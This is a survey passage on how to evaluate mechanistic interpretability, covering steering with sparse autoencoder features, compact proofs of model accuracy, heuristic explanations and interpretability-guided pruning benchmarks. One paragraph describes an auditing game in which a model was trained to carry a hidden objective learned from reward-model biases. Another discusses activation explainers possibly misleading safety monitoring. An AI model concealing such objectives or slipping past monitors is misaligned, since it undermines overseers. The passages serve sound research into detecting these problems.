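Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They steered four models towards ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and found that interventions on internals often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting. The best of the interpretability methods was often the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a middle layer to see which tokens score highest. Steering with it means pushing the residual stream in the direction that the final step turns into a high score for "coffee". It's hardly surprising that the model then writes about coffee, and the result reveals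 little about what normally leads it to do so.

Prompting's high score shows that control doesn't require understanding, but not that steering with a feature would succeed even if the feature's description were wrong. Estimating how often such steering would succeed would require amplifying other features and measuring how often the concept appeared. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) add in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

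### Why a failure is weak evidence too

AxBench doesn't show that the descriptions of the features were wrong, because people can understand something they can't change. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses to the second but can't delay them.

For some sparse autoencoder features, the text that activates them seems to be a poor guide to their effect on the model's output. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which reflect what the model has just read, from output features, which affect what it writes next. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it weakly had little effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. Someone could correctly describe this feature as a detector of the word "primary" but would still fail to steer with it. By contrast, amplifying a feature in layer 22 produced a fluent sentence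 about a girl's messy hair, although the words that most activated it were not the hair-related words it promoted. Features rarely scored high as both input and output features.

Arad and colleagues then gave each feature an output score. They amplified it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the words associated with it rose in the model's predictions. The last row of the table shows the results when they kept only high-scoring features. At layer 31, most of the improvement over AxBench's figure appeared before any selection, so something else in their procedure must have helped. The averages after selection also leave out concepts whose features were filtered out. Even so, the autoencoders had done poorly partly because the wrong features were amplified.

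Sceptics can fairly answer that an output score finds useful features by trying them out, which doesn't require understanding what they represent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, picked features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, whatever those tokens were. This method ignores what the features mean, yet its average steering score on the smaller Gemma model was 0.328, compared with 0.233 for the output score and 0.133 with no selection.

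The results of Jørgensen and Hansen point the other way. They labelled features using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so a feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites but remained below prompting. Adding the output score made only a modest difference. Their chosen features also steered better than random ones when both used the existing public descriptions. AxBench's headline comparison lacks this kind of experimental control. The result suggests that a good account of what activates a feature can carry information about its effects. Other factors also contributed to the improvement over AxBench, since Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature and used simpler labels, which made prompting work better too.

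*From Input to Output* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence by selecting features based on descriptions of what activates them and what amplifying them does. On AxBench concepts with the smaller Gemma model, this method did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, measured across different numbers of retained features. This implies that the output score alone did slightly worse than no filter in this setting. Sparse autoencoders still do not match prompting in any of these later results.

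The same arithmetic as before shows that a failed intervention can be weak evidence against an account. Suppose a difficult edit works 30% of the time if the account is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong (these numbers are invented too). Starting from even odds, a success raises confidence in the account to 75%, but a failure lowers it only to 44%, because failure was likely either way. A failure would count much more against the account if the account had made success nearly certain.

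### Separate scores for understanding and intervention

If successes and failures are both uncertain guides to understanding, one response is to stop using them to measure it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, proposes two scoreboards. One records whether researchers learned something real about how a model represents, computes or generalizes. The other records whether a method made progress on a chosen goal, such as reducing deception. A method can do well on either and badly on the other.

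The post mainly warns that when a research programme tries to track both an intervention score and an understanding score, the first will displace the second. Working with a model's internals is slow and expensive, yet the results have to compete with those of black-box methods, which skip that work. The projects that survive are therefore the ones that improved the intervention score, and people stop asking separately what they learned about the model. Google DeepMind's rule of trying the simplest methods first is open to this objection. The post doesn't count how many promising lines of research ended this way, so its claim is best read as a prediction about incentives.

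The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic presented in May 2026. Anthropic trained Claude to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe structure that isn't there. The post concludes that the method doesn't provide understanding and might also fail as safety monitoring, because its explanations could wrongly indicate that a model was thinking about being tested. The first criticism is strong if understanding means knowing the mechanism. The second describes a possible error without showing how often it happens, and a monitor can be useful despite some errors.

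*Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review of Google DeepMind's approach, raises a different problem, based on Goodhart's law. The more researchers optimize a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal it stands for. In that case, the intervention score would fail even as a measure of useful control.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and scored each one's interpretability by how well automatic descriptions predicted its features' activity. They then compared this score with the autoencoder's AxBench steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, which means roughly that in a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. Interpretability had essentially no relationship with how much an autoencoder gained from the team's feature selection (tau of −0.069).

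The second figure concerns percentage improvement, and an autoencoder that already steers well has less room to improve. The figure therefore may not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. The first figure, the weak correlation, may partly reflect a poor measure of understanding, because Heap and colleagues found that automatic descriptions also score well on networks with random weights.

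### Choosing tasks that wrong accounts fail

People who favour practical tests can accept the likelihood argument and use it to choose better tests. The assumption behind *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks's essay on practical tests, is false for tasks where almost any method works, but researchers can avoid those tasks. A demanding task and a fair comparison with strong baselines can lower the control's success rate from 85% to something like 10%, and a success is then strong evidence of understanding. By this standard, AxBench was an unpromising test, because Marks expects standard methods to do best on most steering tasks.

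Marks's follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, describes a more suitable task. Researchers trained a model to have odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and asked auditors to investigate. The hidden connection between the habits was that the model had learned that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, were biased in favour of such things. Examining the model's internals can reveal that the model is representing these biases when it shows the habits. A mistaken reading of the internals would be unlikely to identify these biases by chance, because it could have pointed to so many other concepts.

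Marks adds that some purely behavioural techniques also worked well in this game, which makes it harder to argue that anyone needed the internals. It also creates a problem for the likelihood ratio, because an auditor might guess the connection from the model's answers and then read it into the activations. A matched control would give other auditors the same answers but activations that carry no information about the connection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several easy ways to construct such controls, including randomizing the weights of a single block or applying the same analysis to a partly trained copy of the model.

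## The view that the explanation itself must be compressed and tested

Some researchers judge an explanation directly instead of by what people can do with it. They ask for an explicit account of how the model produces its behaviour, then measure how short the account is and how much of the behaviour follows from it. Jason Gross, who has led much of this work, told the podcast AXRP in 2025 that one can think of mechanistic interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and that proofs can measure the compression.

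On this view, a smaller model is not a shorter explanation. Pruning half of a large weight matrix still leaves millions of numbers whose functions are unexplained. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the complete record of the arithmetic that produced an output its straightforward explanation. Every network has such a record for each output, pruned or not. The record is accurate and even amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it treats each input separately and compresses nothing. For a circuit that survives pruning, or a student that imitates its teacher, this record is the only explanation available until someone explains how the circuit or student works.

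### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this idea measurable. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP, and vectors of length 32. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

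The team worked out how one of these models did the task, then checked that the others worked the same way. The head gives more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The head copies what it attends to, which raises that number's logit. On the input 10, 50, 30, 20, almost all the attention goes to 50, so the model outputs 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the head but contributes little.

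To test this account, the team used it to write proofs. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program $C$, the verifier, which takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$C(M') \le P\big(M'(t) = \max(t)\big)\quad\text{for every model } M'$$

Here $t$ is a random input. Running the verifier on a particular model therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy, and the proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A mistaken account of the model can loosen the bound but cannot push it above the true accuracy.

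Brute force, the baseline, gets the model's exact accuracy by running it on every input. This requires no account of how the model works, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. At the other extreme, anyone can prove without any computation that the accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should give a better bound with the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less.

The team's "cubic" proof needs only a small part of the account. Roughly speaking, the team proved that a transformer of this kind must get an input such as 10, 50, 30, 20 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These have the same largest and last numbers but only one other number mixed in, such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. "Sub-cubic" proofs also use the claim about attention. They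 group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case within that group. Low-rank versions replace the table of attention scores with a rank-one approximation, since the table's largest component is about 620 times the next.

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2 |
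| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9 |
| Low-rank attention | 4 million | 67.5 |
| Low-rank attention, cruder error bound | 4 million | 28.4 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path, cruder error bound | 4 million | 0.0003 |

The bounds are averages over the 151 models. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Deleting half of a model's weights would, at best, roughly halve the number of operations brute force needs.

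The cubic proof relies only on the model separating into paths and on input order hardly mattering. It doesn't use the most interesting part of the account, that attention rises with the size of the number. The proofs that use the rest of the account guarantee at most about 70% accuracy. So a good bound, like a successful edit, supports only the claims it relies on. The low-rank versions also save no computation at this model size, partly because the team found no efficient way to check the copying step without multiplying out its matrices.

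Gross and colleagues have more direct evidence that tighter bounds correspond to better explanations. Among proofs that treat the attention table as rank one, the bound was tighter for models whose table was closer to rank one, even when the proofs were equally long. They also counted each proof's unexplained dimensions, the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if one accepts the proof's assumptions about structure. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000 and the others 4,000 to 8,000. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer, though the team calls this correlation only suggestive.

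### Compounding structureless errors

The bounds fall so quickly because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of a model to whatever values would do the most damage.

Suppose a model's margin for the right answer is the sum of two parts, and both depend on the last number. When that number is small, the first part is 10 and the second is 0. When it is large, the first is 0 and the second is 10. The margin is always 10, but a verifier that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0, as if the last number could be small and large at once. The averaging trick in the table moves the predictable portion of the second part into the first before taking minimums, which recovers the full 10 in this example.

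The trick works because someone noticed how the two parts are related. After the known structure is removed, the remainder looks like noise, and nobody can say how the noise in different parts of the model is related. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and approximating that product as rank one leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix first would take less computation, but the proof would then have to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. In practice, this gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

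Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. In simple addition, for example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof that has no information about the signs must allow for 100. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why a network's errors don't compound. If so, a poor bound can result from the strictness of proof as much as from a gap in understanding.

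### Two accounts of the same kind of network

Proofs are most useful when researchers disagree, as they did about small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the networks represent the rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a different algorithm for the same task in 2024, based on sorting the rearrangements into subsets called cosets.

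Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, which gives 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements. In the simplest case, the network's weights are built from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement only shuffles these vectors. This structure explains both earlier observations.

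Their verifier works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the account exactly.
2. Run it once. Because of its symmetry, a single run shows by how much the right answer wins on every pair.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the winning margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get these right.

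The team trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. The new account's verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for about half. A verifier based on the coset account guaranteed 0% every time.

Many of the networks with poor bounds turned out not to fit the new account. Without them, the average for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The team looked for networks that didn't fit after seeing the bounds, so selection may have improved that figure. Even so, the failed proofs helped the team discover that they understood some of their networks less well than they had thought.

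Stander's team had also tested the coset account by intervening on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the account could not hold, the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions thus appeared to support a wrong account, which is what the sceptics worry about. The proofs didn't have this problem, but they can fail to support a correct account. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a bound of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation. The coset account does describe individual neurons correctly, and a more generous translation of it into a verifier might have given a better bound.

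*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) fills a similar gap in accounts of networks that do clock arithmetic. Earlier researchers had described an algorithm but left the MLP as a black box. The paper explains the MLP's calculation as a kind of numerical integration and supports this with a formal proof.

### Accuracy, precision and simplicity

Proofs combine two standards, fitting the model and being short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place these in a longer list of qualities, the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which they draw from the philosophy of science. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x$, they define

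$$\text{Accuracy}(E) = P(x\mid E), \qquad \text{Precision}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log P(x\mid E)\big]$$

Accuracy is how probable the observations people made are if the explanation is true. Precision is the average log-probability of the observations we would expect if the explanation were true, so it is higher for explanations that rule out more possibilities. With base-2 logarithms, an explanation that leaves four answers equally likely has a precision of −2, and one that allows only one answer has a precision of 0. "The model prefers bigger numbers" is less precise than "each step up multiplies attention by 3.4". Accuracy is a separate requirement because a precise explanation can still be wrong.

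Simplicity can be measured by the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the choice of measure an open question. The full record of a network's arithmetic is accurate and precise but not simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. Their framework includes practical usefulness as one form of fruitfulness, which is the ability to predict things the explanation wasn't built to fit.

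They regard compact proofs as promising because the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity. But proof length is an imperfect measure of simplicity, since "Attend to the biggest number and copy it" is a very short explanation that takes about two million operations to check.

### Rebuilding a network from its explanation

A more hands-on test is to write the network's algorithm out again from the explanation alone and see whether it works. Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this in 2021 for curve detectors, neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved edges, by setting the weights by hand. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues automated a version of the idea with MIPS, which, as Gross and colleagues describe it, uses interpretability techniques to extract programs from very small recurrent networks. (A recurrent network reads its input one item at a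 time and updates an internal state.)

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, has rebuilt several recurrent networks by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models released in January 2026, includes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights in trained network | List length | Trained accuracy (%) | Hand-built accuracy (%) |
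|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99 | 100 |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 | 99.99 |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 | 99 |

Every hand-built network is more accurate than the trained network it came from, but high accuracy is weak evidence that a reconstruction captures the original. Any programmer can write a perfect program for finding the second-largest number without looking at a network. Better evidence would be that the reconstruction's parts correspond to those of the trained network, or that the two networks make the same mistakes.

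ARC's researchers worked out approximately what five of the 16 neurons in the largest network do. Several of the five track the largest number so far, leaving out one position. By extending this idea to every position, the researchers built a 22-neuron network that works better than the original. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own, and they say they don't fully understand the trained network.

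ARC therefore prefers another test, deducing a network's accuracy from its weights without running it on sample inputs. For the 10-weight network, a handful of calculations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. For the 432-weight network, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the efficiency of sampling. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described models of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

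### Scaling beyond toy models

One objection to these methods is that they work only on toy models, and their supporters largely agree. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, even when there is no reason to suspect one. For instance, guaranteeing how one curve detector affects a later one would require proving that no other neuron cancels the effect.

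ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, which assumes that things are unrelated until someone points out a relationship. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were. However, the estimates aren't guaranteed to be correct, and a newly discovered relationship can show one to be wrong.

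To score such explanations, ARC adds up two quantities in bits: how many coincidences the explanation itself relies on, and how surprising the behaviour remains once one has the explanation. Take a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, costs one bit and brings the total down to

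$$1 + 256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107$$

Stating that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Researchers can also use this method to decide when to stop looking for a shorter explanation. If a network has memorized its facts, a lookup table may be the best available explanation. This could be true of the country each city is in, in which case there would be no elegant account of how the network completes "Paris is located in".

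The most ambitious attempt to extend proofs to language models is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof, which would spare researchers from writing one by hand for each model. Its main model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the error after layer $\ell$, then

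$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \tau_\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\tau_\ell$ is the new error from describing that layer with features. If each layer could magnify differences tenfold, an error in the first layer could be 1,000 times larger three layers later. The resulting bounds say something about a single MLP layer but nothing about the model as a whole.

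Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The features remained about as easy to describe. The penalty makes the explanation simpler, but it has not yet produced a useful guarantee for a whole language model.

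Another option is to change the network to suit the explanation. Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues have a project on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi list as forthcoming. A proof about such a network could be valuable for safety, but it would describe the altered network, not the one researchers set out to understand.

### Short proofs that no one understands

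A computer search for short proofs could find one that gives an excellent bound on a large model, and people could check the proof without understanding why it works. Some of these researchers want something close to this. In *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, Gross gives the automatic discovery of trustworthy explanations as a reason to measure the quality of explanations. ARC hopes to find heuristic explanations by gradient descent, the same kind of process that trains the networks.

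Gross and colleagues reply in their forum post about the proofs paper that a more compact proof of the same bound necessarily encodes more understanding of the model. This is plausible if understanding only requires that a correct account exist, since a proof far shorter than brute force must exploit some real regularity in the weights. It is less plausible if a person has to grasp the account. ARC accepts this distinction and describes its own approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

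Barez and colleagues proposed measuring how much better people predict a model's behavior with an explanation than without it. This measure could distinguish explanations that help people understand a model from proofs that only guarantee its accuracy. For example, a machine-made proof might guarantee that a model is 99% accurate without helping readers predict which inputs the model gets wrong.

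## Does interpretability-guided pruning beat naive pruning?

Interpretability-guided pruning usually beats deleting parts at random or deleting the smallest weights. There is much less evidence that it beats a good black-box method, and in the most direct comparison so far it narrowly lost to one. The two kinds of method are also hard to tell apart, because many guided methods rank components with formulas very similar to those used in black-box pruning.

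### How the scores work

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights to give $y = Wx$. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute value, $|W_{ij}|$. But a small weight can matter if its input is usually large, so Wanda, a widely used method, multiplies the weight by the norm of its input over a sample of text:

$$|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Suppose weight A is 0.5 with an input norm of 0.1, and weight B is 0.1 with an input norm of 10. Magnitude pruning removes B first because it is smaller. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by its input norm, which gives A a score of 0.05 and B a score of 1, so it removes A first.

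Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, show that both methods approximate the same quantity. If pruning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the average squared change in the layer's output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

Magnitude pruning treats $\Sigma$ as the identity matrix, and Wanda uses only the diagonal of $\Sigma$. SparseGPT uses the whole matrix and also adjusts the remaining weights, but it takes more compute.

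All of this concerns the output of one layer, and a large change there may have little effect on the model's answer. The Taylor score estimates the effect on the loss $L$ instead. Removing a weight changes it by $-W_{ij}$, and multiplying this change by the gradient gives

$$L(W_{ij}\to 0) - L \;\approx\; -W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The score is the absolute value of the right-hand side. Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 relevance measure used a derivative in much the same way.

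Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a standard way to find circuits. It scores the connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$. Take the Paris and Rome prompts again, and let $m$ be the difference between the logits of "France" and "Italy". If $x_u$ is the output of $u$ on the Paris prompt and $x'_u$ its output on the Rome prompt, the score is

$$s(u\to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

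This estimates how far $m$ would fall if $v$ received the Rome output of $u$ instead of the Paris output. Activation patching would measure the fall directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for every connection.

The Taylor score and EAP are both first-order estimates: each multiplies a change by a gradient. In one case they are identical. For a unit with output $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$ at a single token, the chain rule gives

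$$\sum_j W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = y_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

The left side sums the Taylor terms for all weights feeding the unit, before taking absolute values. The right side is the attribution-patching estimate for the same unit if the replacement activation is zero and the metric is the loss. In practice, the methods use different replacements and measure different behaviours. Neither requires knowing what a component does, so on a strict definition ranking components by EAP is also a black-box method. The ranking becomes part of an account of the model when a researcher claims that the top-ranked components carry out the behaviour.

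### The CircuitKIT comparison

CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth and colleagues presented in July 2026, contains 13 algorithms for finding circuits, six kinds of test for the results and seven ways to use a circuit to change a model. Every algorithm scores components in the same format, so a researcher can use the same pruning procedure with any algorithm's scores or with black-box scores. This makes matched controls easy to run. Seth and colleagues also tested whether the algorithms recover a known circuit and whether circuits help with fine-tuning.

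For the pruning test, they removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP components from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, without retraining it. They then measured its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The unpruned model answered 75.5% correctly. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. The unpruned model's perplexity was about 11, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

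| Ranking | Type | Accuracy retained (%) | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Black-box | 102.7 | 77.5 | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6 | 74.4 | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7 | 70.0 | 56 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6 | 65.4 | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1 | 43.1 | 36 |
| Random | Control | 51.9 | 39.2 | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2 | 37.9 | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | Black-box | 50.1 | 37.8 | 3,335 |
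| Wanda | Black-box | 50.1 | 37.8 | 13,000 |

Accuracy retained is accuracy after pruning divided by accuracy before. EAP-IG and EAP-GP are versions of EAP that average the gradient over several points between the two prompts' activations. EAP-IG takes these points along a straight line, while EAP-GP takes them along a path that adapts to the model. CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the network.

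Three circuit methods did far better than random choice, magnitude and Wanda, but none matched the Taylor score. IBCircuit came closest. It uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the components, with one term in its objective that preserves task performance and another that pushes the mask towards sparsity. An engineer with no interest in circuits might design a pruning method the same way, so IBCircuit's result is hardly a test of anyone's explanation of the model.

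The circuit methods also varied widely in how much accuracy they retained. Seth and colleagues gave each ranking a patch faithfulness score, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the contrasting prompt. Over ten rankings, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy retained. Unexpectedly, then, the rankings that looked better as explanations tended to be worse for pruning. For example, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) that EAP-IG's circuits were much more faithful than those of plain EAP, but in Seth and colleagues' comparison EAP-IG retained 57.1% of the accuracy and EAP retained 86.6%.

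One possible reason is that patching misses components that do the same thing for both prompts, and deleting those may still break the model. This doesn't explain EAP-IG's result very well, since its pruned model had the lowest perplexity in the table and evidently kept a good deal of general ability. Another possible reason is that patch faithfulness was too easy to achieve. At 30% sparsity the "circuit" is the remaining 70% of the model, and even the magnitude and Wanda rankings scored high on patch faithfulness.

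### Models that always answer "no"

About 62% of the questions in BoolQ's validation set have the answer "yes". A broken model that answers "yes" to everything would therefore retain

$$\frac{0.62}{0.755} \approx 82\%$$

of the original accuracy. One that always answers "no" would get 38% right and retain about 50%. Magnitude, Wanda and CD-T are almost exactly at this second figure, so their pruned models had probably stopped using the question and settled on "no".

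EAP's 86.6% is a worse result than it looks, because it corresponds to an accuracy of 65.4%, only about three percentage points better than always answering "yes". EAP-IG's accuracy of 43.1% is worse than random guessing. This might mean that the pruned model retained little relevant knowledge, or that it retained a fair amount but had developed a strong bias towards "no". The correlation of −0.78 has the same problem, because part of the difference between two rankings may come from which answer the damaged model favours. Reporting accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" questions would help to distinguish lost knowledge from a bias towards one answer.

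The test also used one random seed, and the table covers one model and one task. Seth and colleagues took the table from a broader audit, *Faithfulness is not actionability*, which covers two models and two tasks and was under review when they presented CircuitKIT. They say that the pattern recurs qualitatively on a Gemma model and on the second task, but that the correlation changes sign between tasks. The correlation of −0.78 is therefore not enough to conclude that faithful circuits generally prune badly, though it does show that a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee good pruning.

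### Larger wins against weaker competitors

Other studies report more impressive victories for guided methods, mostly over magnitude and Wanda. One family of methods uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes credit for it backwards. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to a total input of $z_j$ at unit $j$, it receives the same proportion of $j$'s relevance:

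$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so a unit with relevance 8 that received 3 from one input and 1 from another passes back 6 and 2. In a simple network of ReLU units without bias terms, this rule gives exactly activation times gradient, but the versions for transformers add special rules for attention.

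*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer et al., 2025) replaces Wanda's score with relevance, averaged over a set of reference texts, and removes the least relevant weights. Using general text gives an ordinary compressed model, while using examples of one task gives a circuit for that task. To remove toxic behaviour, the method looks for weights that are relevant to toxic text but not to general text. The paper reports large reductions in the size of Llama and OPT models with little loss of performance. An earlier paper on image classifiers, *Pruning by Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi et al.), tuned the settings of the attribution method for pruning and reached higher compression than previous work. Such tuning makes sense for compression, but it weakens the inference from pruning results to understanding, because a score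 tuned to prune well may do so without describing the model well.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven rankings on five language models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. They zeroed whole rows of the weight matrices, each of which produces one number in a layer's output, beginning with the rows that a ranking placed last. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B at 30% sparsity:

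| Ranking | Perplexity | Mean accuracy on eight tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 31.6 |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 30.8 |
| Wanda, adapted to rows | 360,083 | 28.5 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 29.9 |
| LRP | 830 | 29.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 38.3 |
| Average of LRP and integrated gradients ranks | 66 | 39.2 |

The attribution methods won on perplexity by a factor of more than a hundred, and they clearly won on the other four models too. But the unpruned model's mean accuracy was 67.1%, so pruning by any of the seven rankings had left it unusable in practice. LRP had about 900 times lower perplexity than random pruning, but its accuracy was also slightly lower. The results at 10% sparsity, where integrated gradients and the average of the two rankings kept accuracy at about 58%, are more useful.

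The black-box methods in this test were also weak. Removing only 5% of rows from Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity from 16.5 to 13,100 with magnitude pruning and to 993 with random pruning. Because magnitude pruning did much worse than random pruning here, it poorly represents black-box methods in general. Wanda's designers intended it for individual weights, and Gupte and colleagues describe magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT as still functional at 50% sparsity when they remove weights individually. Eswar and colleagues did not include the Taylor score, which came first in the CircuitKIT test.

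Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, compare their method with Wanda for pruning individual weights. They switch off each attention head in turn and measure how much the loss rises on reasoning problems. They rescale this rise to a factor $I$ between 1 and 10 for each head, then remove the weights with the lowest $|W_{ij}|\cdot I$. MLP weights get the average factor of the heads in the same layer, which assumes that important MLPs are in the same layers as important heads.

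On Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 20% sparsity, this method scored 70.8% on a set of difficult science questions, and Wanda scored 43.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method scored 65.4% and Wanda scored 72.1%. Oddly, Wanda scored only 59.5% on GSM8K at 10% sparsity, so removing twice as many weights apparently improved its score by more than 12 points. A difference that large makes it hard to trust any single win or loss in the comparison. Sheth and colleagues tested their method only against Wanda and the unpruned model. Shuffling the factors among the heads would have been a good matched control, because it would have shown whether measuring each head's effect helped at all.

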